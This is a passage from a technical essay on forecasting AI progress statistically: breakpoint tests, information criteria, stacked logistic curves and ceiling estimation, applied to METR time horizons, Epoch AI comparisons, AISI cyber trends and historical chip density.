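The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a simpler way to decide how many breaks to allow. It is n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n), where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated quantities. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest BIC. In the example, going from one line to two reduces RSS from 12 to 8, which lowers the first term by 20·ln(12/8), or 8.1, while each extra quantity adds ln(20), or 3.0, to the second. If the forecaster knew the date of the break beforehand, the second line adds two quantities, or 6.0, and the model with the break has the lower BIC. If the date was also estimated from the data, the second line adds three quantities, or 9.0, and the single line has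 the lower BIC.

In their basic form, these methods assume independent errors. If the series follows a random walk, its errors are far from independent, and a few good years in a row can lift it well above its old line and look just like a break. One remedy is to test whether the average change from one period to the next has shifted, although the noise in a short record can easily hide such a shift.

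### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. A year later, Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up during the period since 2023, using four measures: the ECI, the log of METR's 50% horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

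| Curve | Form | Can it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yes |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint, chosen by BIC | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct), c > 0 | No |
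| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

(Because the horizons are already in logs, a single line here means exponential growth in hours, and the "exponential" means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.)

Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, predicted everything after it, then added one more observation and repeated. The first stretch ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main score. It reached the same main conclusions on all four versions of the data it tested: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series that prevent a busy month of releases from looking like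 faster progress.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on time horizons, the ECI and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best.

There is strong evidence that progress sped up on the first three measures, but much weaker evidence for this particular shape. To test each winner, Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily series, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Several accelerating curves did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. These curves are close together over the past three years but diverge widely over the next three, because the hyperbola reaches infinity on a finite date while the reasoning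 split continues in a straight line.

The result is also not evidence against an approaching plateau, because six of the eight curves could not have bent downwards whatever the data, and none had a ceiling.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Expanding-window validation keeps later scores out of each fit, but the person choosing which curves to test can still see them. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and a forecaster would have had no obvious reason to leave room for one. Other splits, such as by whether a model can read images, would have looked just as sensible. The piecewise line is closer to what someone could have used then, because its breakpoint is estimated from the data, but that is possible only after the trend has changed.

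The label "reasoning" is also somewhat imprecise, because Epoch AI notes that within the same few months developers also expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and gave models more computing power while they answered. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A statistical model of what drives progress, fitted to these measures, might therefore overstate the effect of reasoning training on other kinds of work.

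### METR's doubling times

The slope of METR's trend depends on the start date. The writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 188 days (6.2 months) for the whole period and about 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023, with data up to April 2026. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's 80% horizons to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. All these figures predate the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November.

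A jump steepens any single line fitted across it, so a slow stretch, a jump and a fast stretch can together give a slope as steep as the fast stretch alone. This could explain why starting the fit in 2023 gives the same pace as starting in late 2024, even if reasoning models caused the speed-up. Year-by-year figures are consistent with this explanation. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

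The time scale probably contributed too. Between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, the leading models' horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. This may have made progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster, but it can't explain why horizons kept doubling so quickly after they passed 30 minutes.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the slope less than it affects the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times on those tasks too short relative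 to the rest and could change the slope.

The choice of start date has a much larger effect. Over two years, horizons grow about 15-fold under a single exponential fitted to the whole period, and 50-fold under one fitted to the same chart from 2023 onward.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes running into this problem in January 2026. At the time, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low.

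In a year, five hours grows to 19 hours at the whole-period rate and 36 hours at the rate since 2023. The result reported for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, about a working week, is much closer to 36. It is a single result from different tasks, but it suggests that a fair baseline should use recent data as well as the full record. Beating only the seven-year trend is weak evidence for a richer model.

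### Two cyber models above the trend

AISI runs its own time-horizon tests on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI considers it unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

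The February figure doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range is a check for outliers rather than a full margin of error, because it doesn't account for errors that affect every model, such as wrong guesses about how long the tasks take people (AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of them). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the safety firm Lyptus Research that also shows a speed-up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

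It is hard to tell how far above the trend the two new models are, because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Even an exact measurement would leave several explanations open. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Mythos was a fluke, whether Anthropic was catching up after falling behind the trend, or whether it had increased training compute by an amount it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Todd also considers a lasting acceleration, caused either by AI learning general skills for long tasks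 or by AI speeding up Anthropic's research, but finds chance and a one-off increase in compute more plausible.

The explanations imply different forecasts. If the result was a fluke, the next model should return to the old line. A repeatable gain that doesn't change the pace would put later models on a parallel line above the old one, while a lasting acceleration would make the line steeper. If Anthropic brought forward compute it would have used later, progress could be slower than the old trend for a while.

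The two baselines also respond very differently to one surprising model. Suppose 12 models are evenly spaced over about two years, with a doubling time of four months, except that the last one is a full doubling above the trend. That model makes a least-squares line only slightly steeper, reducing its doubling time to 3.7 months. A random walk starts its next forecast from the new model, so every later forecast rises by the full doubling, and the drift rises as well. The random walk therefore adjusts immediately to a real jump, but it also carries a measurement error into every later forecast until another model corrects it.

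### How long a change takes to show

Suppose the doubling time suddenly falls from seven months to four. The slope goes from 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year to 3, a difference of 1.29. Suppose too that six record-setting models come out each year at even intervals, and that their horizons scatter around the trend independently, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings (a factor of 1.6). If the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and fits a new line to the n models released since the change, the standard error of the new slope is

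0.7 / √(n(n² − 1)/432)

The 432 is 12 × 6², because the models come out a sixth of a year apart. The first comes out two months after the change and the eighth after 16 months. With eight models, the standard error is 0.65, so the new slope should be about two standard errors from the old one.

The wait depends on what the forecaster is willing to assume and how much evidence is enough.

| Evidence wanted | Models needed | Months |
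|---|---|---|
| Expected difference of two standard errors, with the new line joined to the old one at a known date | 5 | 10 |
| Expected difference of two standard errors, with the new line free to start at any level | 8 | 16 |
| Roughly an 80% chance of seeing a difference of at least two standard errors | 10 | 20 |
| Expected difference of three standard errors, as a rough allowance for searching for the date | 11 | 22 |

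Sixteen months is therefore fairly optimistic, and even then the measured difference has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. Recent readings are also noisier than the example assumes. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings from measurement alone. That much noise would stretch the 16 months to about 19. Better measurement would shorten the delay more than extra releases would. Halving the scatter would cut the 16 months to about 10, while releasing twelve models a year instead of six would cut them only to about 13, because the delay shrinks with the cube root of the number of releases.

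The history of reasoning models is consistent with this arithmetic. Epoch AI published its comparison in April 2026, 19 months after the release of o1. By then Mythos Preview was out and forecasters were arguing about the next possible break.

After 16 months in the example, horizons are 3.3 times as long as the old trend predicted. A forecaster would notice a change well before then, but a jump and a steeper slope look much alike at first, so detecting a steeper slope takes six months longer when the new line can start at any level. A random walk has the advantage of correcting for the higher level with each new AI model, without anyone having to identify the driver. Only its estimate of the growth rate lags. A stacked model has to improve on that, perhaps by using information from outside the trend, such as a new training method, before the slope has visibly changed.

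A stall is easier to detect in principle. If growth stopped completely after doubling every four months, five more models, released over ten months, would be enough to detect the change under the same assumptions. But those models would set few or no records, so a chart of record-setting models would stop gaining points. A forecaster watching for a plateau should therefore fit the trend to all the main releases, including those that set no records.

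## Building a trend from several logistic curves

A stacked model needs a rule for combining its curves. Let σᵢ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−rᵢ(t − mᵢ))) be the progress of driver i, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at the midpoint mᵢ. Forecasters can combine the drivers in three ways.

| Construction | Formula | Effect of a finished driver |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | y = y₀ + Σ Kᵢσᵢ(t) | Adds Kᵢ to y |
| Log sum | log₁₀ y = c + Σ kᵢσᵢ(t) | Multiplies y by 10 to the power kᵢ |
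| Product | y = y₀ · Π (1 + gᵢσᵢ(t)) | Multiplies y by 1 + gᵢ |

In the raw sum, each driver adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, while in the log sum and the product it multiplies the level the others have reached. Suppose pretraining raises the time horizon from 1 minute to 10, and reasoning training then raises it to 100. In the raw sum, these are gains of 9 and 90 minutes, and in the product they are two factors of ten. If pretraining had stalled at 5 minutes, the raw sum would give a final horizon of 95 minutes and the product would give 50. Reasoning training works on top of a pretrained model, so the product is probably closer to the truth, although the gains needn't multiply exactly.

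Data from a single driver can't distinguish the raw sum from the product, because y₀ + Kσ(t) is the same curve as y₀(1 + gσ(t)) with g = K/y₀. The two differ only once a second driver is under way.

The log sum and the product can give a driver the same effect at the start and end but different timing in between. If a driver eventually multiplies y by ten, then by the midpoint m the log sum has multiplied y by √10, or about 3.2, which is half the gain on a log scale, while the product has multiplied it by 1 + 9/2, or 5.5. On a log chart, the product's driver rises roughly in a straight line at rate r and levels off near m, so it reaches half of its log gain ln(10)/(2r) before m. With r = 2 per year, that is about seven months. A midpoint from one construction therefore can't be compared directly with a midpoint from the other.

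The forecaster must separately choose the scale for measuring errors. One can write y as a raw sum but fit its logarithm, so that a 10% miss in 1970 counts as much as a 10% miss today. In a fit to y itself, the latest and largest values dominate. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon, so adding logistic curves directly to the index amounts to a log sum.

In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) proposed a variant in which a single growing quantity has a moving ceiling. The quantity y grows at rate r(1 − y/K(t)), and the ceiling K(t) rises along a logistic curve as people invent technologies that lift the limit. If the quantity had reached its ceiling and a new technology suddenly raised that ceiling tenfold, growth would resume at once at 90% of its maximum rate. In a raw sum, by contrast, the new driver starts from almost nothing and takes a while to noticeably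 affect the total.

### When a stack looks exponential

The tidiest case is a raw sum of evenly spaced curves,

y(t) = Σ Gⁱ · σ(r(t − iD))

where i runs over all the whole numbers, each ceiling is G times the one before, and the midpoints are D years apart. Moving D years ahead replaces every curve with its successor, which has the same shape and is G times as high. So y(t + D) = G · y(t), and the log of y rises by ln(G) every D years. The average growth rate is ln(G)/D. With ceilings rising tenfold and midpoints three years apart, it is ln(10)/3, or 0.77 per year, and y doubles about every 11 months.

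There is one condition. The raw sum is finite only if r is greater than ln(G)/D, which means that each driver must climb faster than the trend that the drivers produce together. Otherwise the faint early tails of later, much larger curves outweigh the curve that is supposed to be carrying progress. A real stack has a last curve, and if it broke this rule, the last curve would supply most of the growth from the beginning. A forecaster whose fitted stack breaks the rule has really fitted one long logistic curve with some small bumps on it. (The log sum and the product don't need the condition, since a driver in the distant future multiplies today's level by almost exactly 1.)

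Such a stack can closely follow a straight line on a log chart. With r = 2 per year, the local doubling time varies between about 8 and 17 months within each three-year cycle, but these swings cancel so quickly that y stays within about 15% of the line. Recent time-horizon estimates are far too noisy to show a deviation of that size.

In this example, the curves with ceilings of 1, 10 and 100 have their midpoints in years 0, 3 and 6, and there are no later curves.

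| Year | Successors keep arriving | No successor after year 6's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 61 |
| 7 | 118 | 99 |
| 8 | 232 | 109 |
| 9 | 636 | 111 |
| 12 | 6,362 | 111 |

In year 6 the two futures differ by 4%. Even without a successor, y is growing at 0.82 per year, slightly faster than the long-run average, because the current driver is in the steep part of its curve, but two years later growth has nearly stopped. A forecaster who fits the trend through year 6 sees no sign of this slowdown in the data.

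Real drivers are less regular. With irregular drivers, the average growth rate over a long period is the total rise in the log of the ceilings divided by the total time between midpoints.

### Finding the curves in the data

Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, introduced the two-curve raw sum for systems that grow in two phases, whether overlapping or one after the other. It has six parameters: a ceiling, a rate and a midpoint for each curve. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, applied it to population. For England from 1541 to 1975, they fitted a first curve with a ceiling of 5 million and a second, centred on 1892, that added 48 million. For Japan, they added curves of 28 million and 103 million to a base of 5 million.

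Those ceilings are forecasts that can now be checked. England passed its combined ceiling of 53 million around 2011 and had 56.5 million people at the 2021 census. Japan peaked near 128 million, below its ceiling of 136 million, and has been shrinking since, which no sum of rising logistic curves can reproduce. Neither miss is large. But when Marchetti and colleagues fitted four curves to the United States, one for each long economic expansion, they conceded that "equally good alternative fits exist" and that the method does not predict what will come next.

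Meyer, Yung and Ausubel extended the method to any number of curves in a program called Loglet Lab (a loglet is a logistic component, by analogy with a wavelet). Lavrova, Postnikov and colleagues (2017) illustrate the procedure in *Bi-logistic model for disease dynamics caused by Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Russia*. They turned yearly tuberculosis rates from 1980 to 2014 into a running total, took first estimates for two curves from Loglet Lab, and adjusted them to fit more closely. They then subtracted each fitted curve from the data to isolate the part left for the other. Finally, they expressed each remainder as a share of its curve's ceiling and plotted the log-odds of that share. This is the Fisher–Pry transform, which forecasters also use for the market shares of old and new technologies.

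Both remainders were fairly straight on a log-odds scale, as logistic curves are. This check is weaker than it looks because the points on each line depend on the other fitted curve and on an estimated ceiling, so an error in the decomposition would affect both plots.

Fitting the curves is a nonlinear least-squares problem. A formula gives the best coefficients for a straight line, but for a sum of logistic curves a computer has to search. It starts from a guess, calculates how each prediction would change if each parameter moved a little, takes a step that reduces the squared errors, and repeats until no small step reduces them further. The search stops at the nearest local minimum, and a sum of logistic curves has many. Two neighbouring curves can swap roles, or one curve can stretch to cover both rises while the other shrinks to fit a bit of noise.

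Good starting values therefore matter a great deal. *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics. Cross country compartison* (2024) describes one way to get them, which is to find the strongest wave in the series, subtract it, and repeat on what remains. Another approach is to search from many starting points at once. *Kinetics of Mycoprotein Production from Alternative Carbon Substrates* (2026), on the growth of a food fungus, does this with an algorithm that keeps a population of candidate parameter sets and combines the better ones.

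A close fit doesn't show that the waves are real. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) applies the same find-and-subtract method to a noise-free Gompertz curve, a single lopsided S-curve whose growth tails off more slowly than a logistic curve's. Three logistic curves reproduced it with an R² of 0.9998 and a largest error of 1.8% of the ceiling, so treating each component as a driver would wrongly suggest three drivers.

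### Choosing the number of curves

An extra curve, like an extra breakpoint, nearly always improves the fit, so the forecaster again needs a penalty for complexity. The usual choice for stacks is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The symbols are those of the BIC, and again the lowest value wins. The last term is the correction for small samples, and with stacks it does most of the work. Each curve adds three quantities, and the size of the noise adds one more. For 20 AI models, the requirements rise steeply:

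| Change | Reduction in RSS needed |
|---|---|
| One curve to two | 47% |
| Two curves to three | 65% |
| Three curves to four | 88% |

With six curves, k is 19, so the denominator of the last term is zero and the criterion is undefined. Twenty observations are too few to support six drivers, even if each driver has a persuasive explanation.

If two models' AICc values differ by Δ, the model with the lower value has roughly exp(Δ/2) times as much support from the data, after the penalty for extra parameters. A difference of 6 therefore means about 20 times as much support. Like the tests for breakpoints, this calculation assumes independent errors. When the errors follow a random walk instead, the AICc tends to favour adding curves that only fit random drift.

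### Six waves of chip density

Burg and Ausubel made the most careful comparison of this kind on a technology. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the chip from Fairchild or, later, Intel with the most transistors per square millimetre. Using density rather than transistors per chip matters because chips also grew larger, and a larger chip can hold more transistors of the same size.

The baseline was a two-stage exponential that doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973. Its AICc was −26. A raw sum of two logistic curves with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, fitted on a log scale, had an AICc of −40, and six curves had an AICc of −46.

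| Curve | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling, log₁₀ of density | Gain on previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 6.1 | 1.26 | – |
| B | 1972 | 5.5 | 2.54 | 19× |
| C | 1980 | 7.5 | 3.45 | 8× |
| D | 1991 | 5.3 | 4.49 | 11× |
| E | 1999 | 4.9 | 5.83 | 22× |
| F | 2008 | 9.5 | 6.9–7.0 | about 13× |

(The published table prints 9.95 for the last ceiling, beside an interval of 6.9 to 7.0, so 9.95 is evidently a misprint.)

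The six curves show how a stack of logistic curves can approximate an exponential. Their ceilings rose by 5.7 powers of ten in the 42 years between the first and last midpoints, or one doubling every 27 months. Each curve climbed faster than that on its own. The gains from one curve to the next and the waits between them both varied by a factor of about two, yet the combined trend looked like a steady law for half a century.

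It is harder to say whether separate drivers produced the waves. Burg and Ausubel link curve A to the planar transistor, B to the metal-oxide transistor, C to silicon gates and F to deep-ultraviolet lithography. They name no technology explicitly for D, and they link E to a product, the 80486 processor. To find starting values, they also looked specifically for a steep rise followed by several nearly flat years. Chip densities do have such flat years, but Burg and Ausubel point out that this is partly because manufacturers keep selling products made with an established process to earn back what it cost. A flat stretch of that kind is little evidence about the limits of a technology.

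The two-curve model beats the exponential by 14 points, but the six-curve model beats the two-curve model by only 6. All three scores come from the same data used to set the parameters, so comparing the models with later data is a more interesting test.

Both stacks level off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Intel's densest chips were close to that in 2013, at around 8 million. Its Core M processor exceeded that ceiling in 2014, with 1.3 billion transistors on 82 mm², or 16 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 of 2022, made by TSMC, has 80 billion on 814 mm², or 98 million per square millimetre, about ten times the ceiling. Extending the 33-month doubling from 8 million in 2013 would have given about 77 million in 2022.

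The comparison isn't quite fair, since it switches from Intel to the industry's leading manufacturer, and Intel fell behind during those years. Burg and Ausubel also expected density to rise beyond 10 million. They wrote in 2021 that the next wave was due, and they fitted a further logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves to project how many more would come. This projection, which they called speculative, gave one or possibly two more waves before density saturated. One more tenfold wave would give about 100 million, close to the H100. They were therefore right that another wave would come, but the curves fitted to the six waves didn't include it and were too low by a factor of ten. The exponential did well because it included the next wave's growth without anyone having to predict that wave.

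### Counting AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the same idea to AI. They fitted a raw sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of systems in a list of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, using one curve for each of the three booms that histories of AI usually describe. The midpoints fell in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third curve was by far the largest, with a ceiling of 1,665 systems compared with 63 for the second. They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there was a fundamental breakthrough.

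On the AIC, which omits the small-sample correction, the three curves scored 168.6 and a single exponential scored 443.7. Jin and colleagues take this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth in AI. But a log-periodic power law scored 168.9. Researchers devised that curve for stock-market bubbles, and it speeds up, with ever quicker oscillations, towards a critical date at which the formula breaks down. A gap of 0.3 favours the logistic curves by a factor of about 1.2, which is nothing. Two formulas with opposite implications for the next decade thus describe the record equally well. (On academic systems alone the logistic curves won clearly, by 86.8 to 156.6.)

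The forecast of a plateau also relies on data that cover less than half of the third curve, because that curve's midpoint, in mid-2024, falls after the last observation. The fitted midpoint and rate almost entirely determine the dates 2035 to 2040. The formula for the 95% band around the forecast is much like the one for a straight line and has no term for uncertainty about the ceiling.

Cumulative counts make any smooth curve appear to fit well, because a running total can only rise and each value includes all the earlier ones. If the number of new systems each year differs from the model by an independent random amount, then after 50 years the error in the total has a correlation of 0.99 with the previous year's error. Sixty points on such a curve therefore carry much less information than sixty independent measurements, but the AIC treats them as independent and so exaggerates the differences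 between models. Here, a single logistic curve that misses two of the three waves still had an R² of 0.985. Fitting the number of new systems each year would be a much harder test.

A more basic problem is that a count of systems doesn't measure what they can do. A checkers program from the 1950s and GPT-4 each add one to the total. A cumulative count levels off only if people almost stop producing famous systems. Jin and colleagues' third curve implies about 96 new systems a year at its peak in 2024 and about 10 a year by 2040. That drop might happen because AI had stopped improving, or because a few companies were making all the important advances in a small number of very capable models. Capability could also stall while the count kept climbing, just as manufacturers kept building new jets after the airspeed record stopped moving. METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months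 well after the supposed peak, which doesn't refute a claim about counts but does show how little we can learn about ability from the count.

Jin and colleagues checked their result against the cumulative number of AI papers on a preprint server and again found a midpoint near the end of 2024. Both running totals come from the same boom, so this check doesn't test the model on later data. That would require fitting the curves to only the early part of the record and comparing the forecast with what followed. Their first two curves level off at a combined 79 systems, so a forecaster who had found exactly those curves in 2000 would have predicted a plateau near 79. By 2023 the fitted total was roughly ten times as high because a third wave had arrived.

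Fitting two S-curves to time horizons avoids the problem with counts, because time horizons measure ability. But the forecast still depends mainly on where the current curve levels off.

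## Estimating where the current curve will level off

A logistic curve with ceiling K can be written in terms of E, the exponential it starts from:

y = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is small compared with K, the ceiling barely affects the readings.

### How little early readings say about a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon is about 5 hours today and has been doubling every four months. The table shows how it would grow, in hours, with no ceiling and with three very different ceilings.

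| | No ceiling | K = 5,000 | K = 500 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Today | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| In one year | 40 | 40 | 37 | 22 |
| In two years | 320 | 301 | 195 | 43 |

Curves with ceilings of 50 and 5,000 hours give time horizons today that differ by about 9%. Actual measurements are much less precise than that. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a measured horizon of about this length, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

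Suppose readings scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, and each one lands exactly on the 5,000-hour curve. Today's reading then favours that ceiling over the 50-hour one by a factor of 1.02, next year's by a factor of 2, and the following year's by a factor of about 3,000. By the third reading, the lower curve would have reached 86% of its ceiling, so the evidence becomes decisive only when the plateau has nearly arrived or clearly hasn't. These factors overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat the growth rate as known. A forecaster who has to estimate it from the same data can explain a slight bend by a slightly slower exponential.

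The inflection point is easy to miss on a log chart because the logistic curve is only one doubling below the exponential there. At that point the exponential, E, equals the ceiling, K, and the logistic curve is at K/2.

All this assumes that growth slows in the logistic way, meaning that the growth rate falls in a straight line as y rises. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, that instead grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Below that point, you couldn't tell one ceiling from another, even with infinitely many perfect readings. So a ceiling estimated from early data comes largely from the assumed formula, and nobody knows whether drivers of AI progress follow it.

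### Simulated curves and a real epidemic

The standard figures for the uncertainty come from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), which reports about 35,000 fits to artificial data that Theodore Modis carried out with Alain Debecker. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

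Measurements of time horizons are far too imprecise to meet the accuracy condition. The other condition, that the data cover half the range, cannot be checked without already knowing the ceiling. The artificial data also came from logistic curves, which real progress may not follow. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier ran a similar simulation. Even with more than 40 points, reaching into the steep middle section, the fitted curve did not match the true one until the data began to level off.

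The errors also tend to be in one direction. After some 15,000 to 20,000 fits to real series, Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program tends to put the ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues found a related pattern in a simulated epidemic, where the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. A forecaster whose fit puts the inflection point close to the present should therefore doubt that estimate.

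Spain's first wave of COVID-19 shows the same difficulty in real data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with a lockdown to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, and the number of cases was visibly bending below its exponential path. Yet only 26% of the futures consistent with the data contained a peak caused by the lockdown. In the other 74%, the lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it. The peak came around 18 April. (Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so 26% may have been a fair estimate for the rules in force until then.)

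The bend was ambiguous because weak and strong lockdowns both cause it. With the middle values of the fitted parameters, cases at first double every 1.7 days, then slow over several weeks until they double about every 31 days. Despite this slowdown, cases don't peak until the virus begins to run out of people to infect. Castro and colleagues then generated error-free data from those values and refitted the model to the growing phase. The predicted futures still varied widely, so better data would not have been enough to predict the outcome.

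A real slowdown in the AI time-horizon trend could therefore be a curve nearing its ceiling or a change from one exponential to a slower one. The two look alike for some time.

### Two S-curves fitted to time horizons

The best-known attempt to estimate a ceiling for AI is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by the Wharton team whose forecast the next model exceeded. The paper uses METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It first fits a single logistic curve, choosing the ceiling, rate and midpoint that minimize the squared errors in the horizons themselves. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR had dismissed a near-term plateau partly because its own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

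Their other model has one S-curve for base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b and r are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. The inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from pretraining were starting to slow just as o1 appeared, and reasoning training kept the trend going. Ge and colleagues also tried the same formula with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces.

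| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes | What the fit optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.4 | 5 | Squared error in the horizon |
| Product of sigmoids | 203.7 | 14 | Likelihood of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 | Squared error in the log of the horizon |
| Product with splines | 511.8 | 23 | Likelihood of the task results |
| Product of exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 | Likelihood of the task results |

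(The typical error is the square root of the score, taking the horizons to be in minutes.)

The single sigmoid scores much better than METR's exponential, but it's the only curve in the table whose fit minimized the quantity being scored. The product of sigmoids shows how much this matters. It reduces to the single sigmoid when γ₂ is zero, so a fit by the same criterion could have matched or beaten the single sigmoid's score of 27.4. Its actual score was more than seven times worse because it was fitted by a different criterion.

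The newest models also dominate the score, because their horizons are the longest and the fit uses raw numbers. A 20% miss on GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, adds about 19,000 times as much to the score as a 20% miss on a model with a one-minute horizon. In METR's fit, which uses logs, the two misses count equally. This difference in weighting and the instability of logistic fits probably explain most of the disagreement about the inflection point. METR gives that instability as a reason for not using logistic curves at all, since small changes in the early data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

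Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison is unfair because the curves optimize different things, that all the errors are in-sample, meaning they were measured on the same 15 models used in the fitting, and that their own models have more parameters. They give fewer warnings about the reasoning curve. Its inflection point lies more than six months after the last observation, so the data cover less than half of it, and reasoning models had existed for only 14 months.

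*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses the same method to fit four trends in ability to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2: a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon, reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 on average. One of the accelerating curves gets there in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never does.

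### The theorem about multiplied sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about how a series of technologies can produce rapid growth and then a plateau. They simplify by multiplying k logistic curves of equal steepness, each with a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint α after the previous one:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

Before time 0, f grows like exp(kx). Between time 0 and the last midpoint it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), and after the last midpoint it stays between ¼ and 1. These bounds hold up to a constant factor, so they give the overall shape of f but not its exact values.

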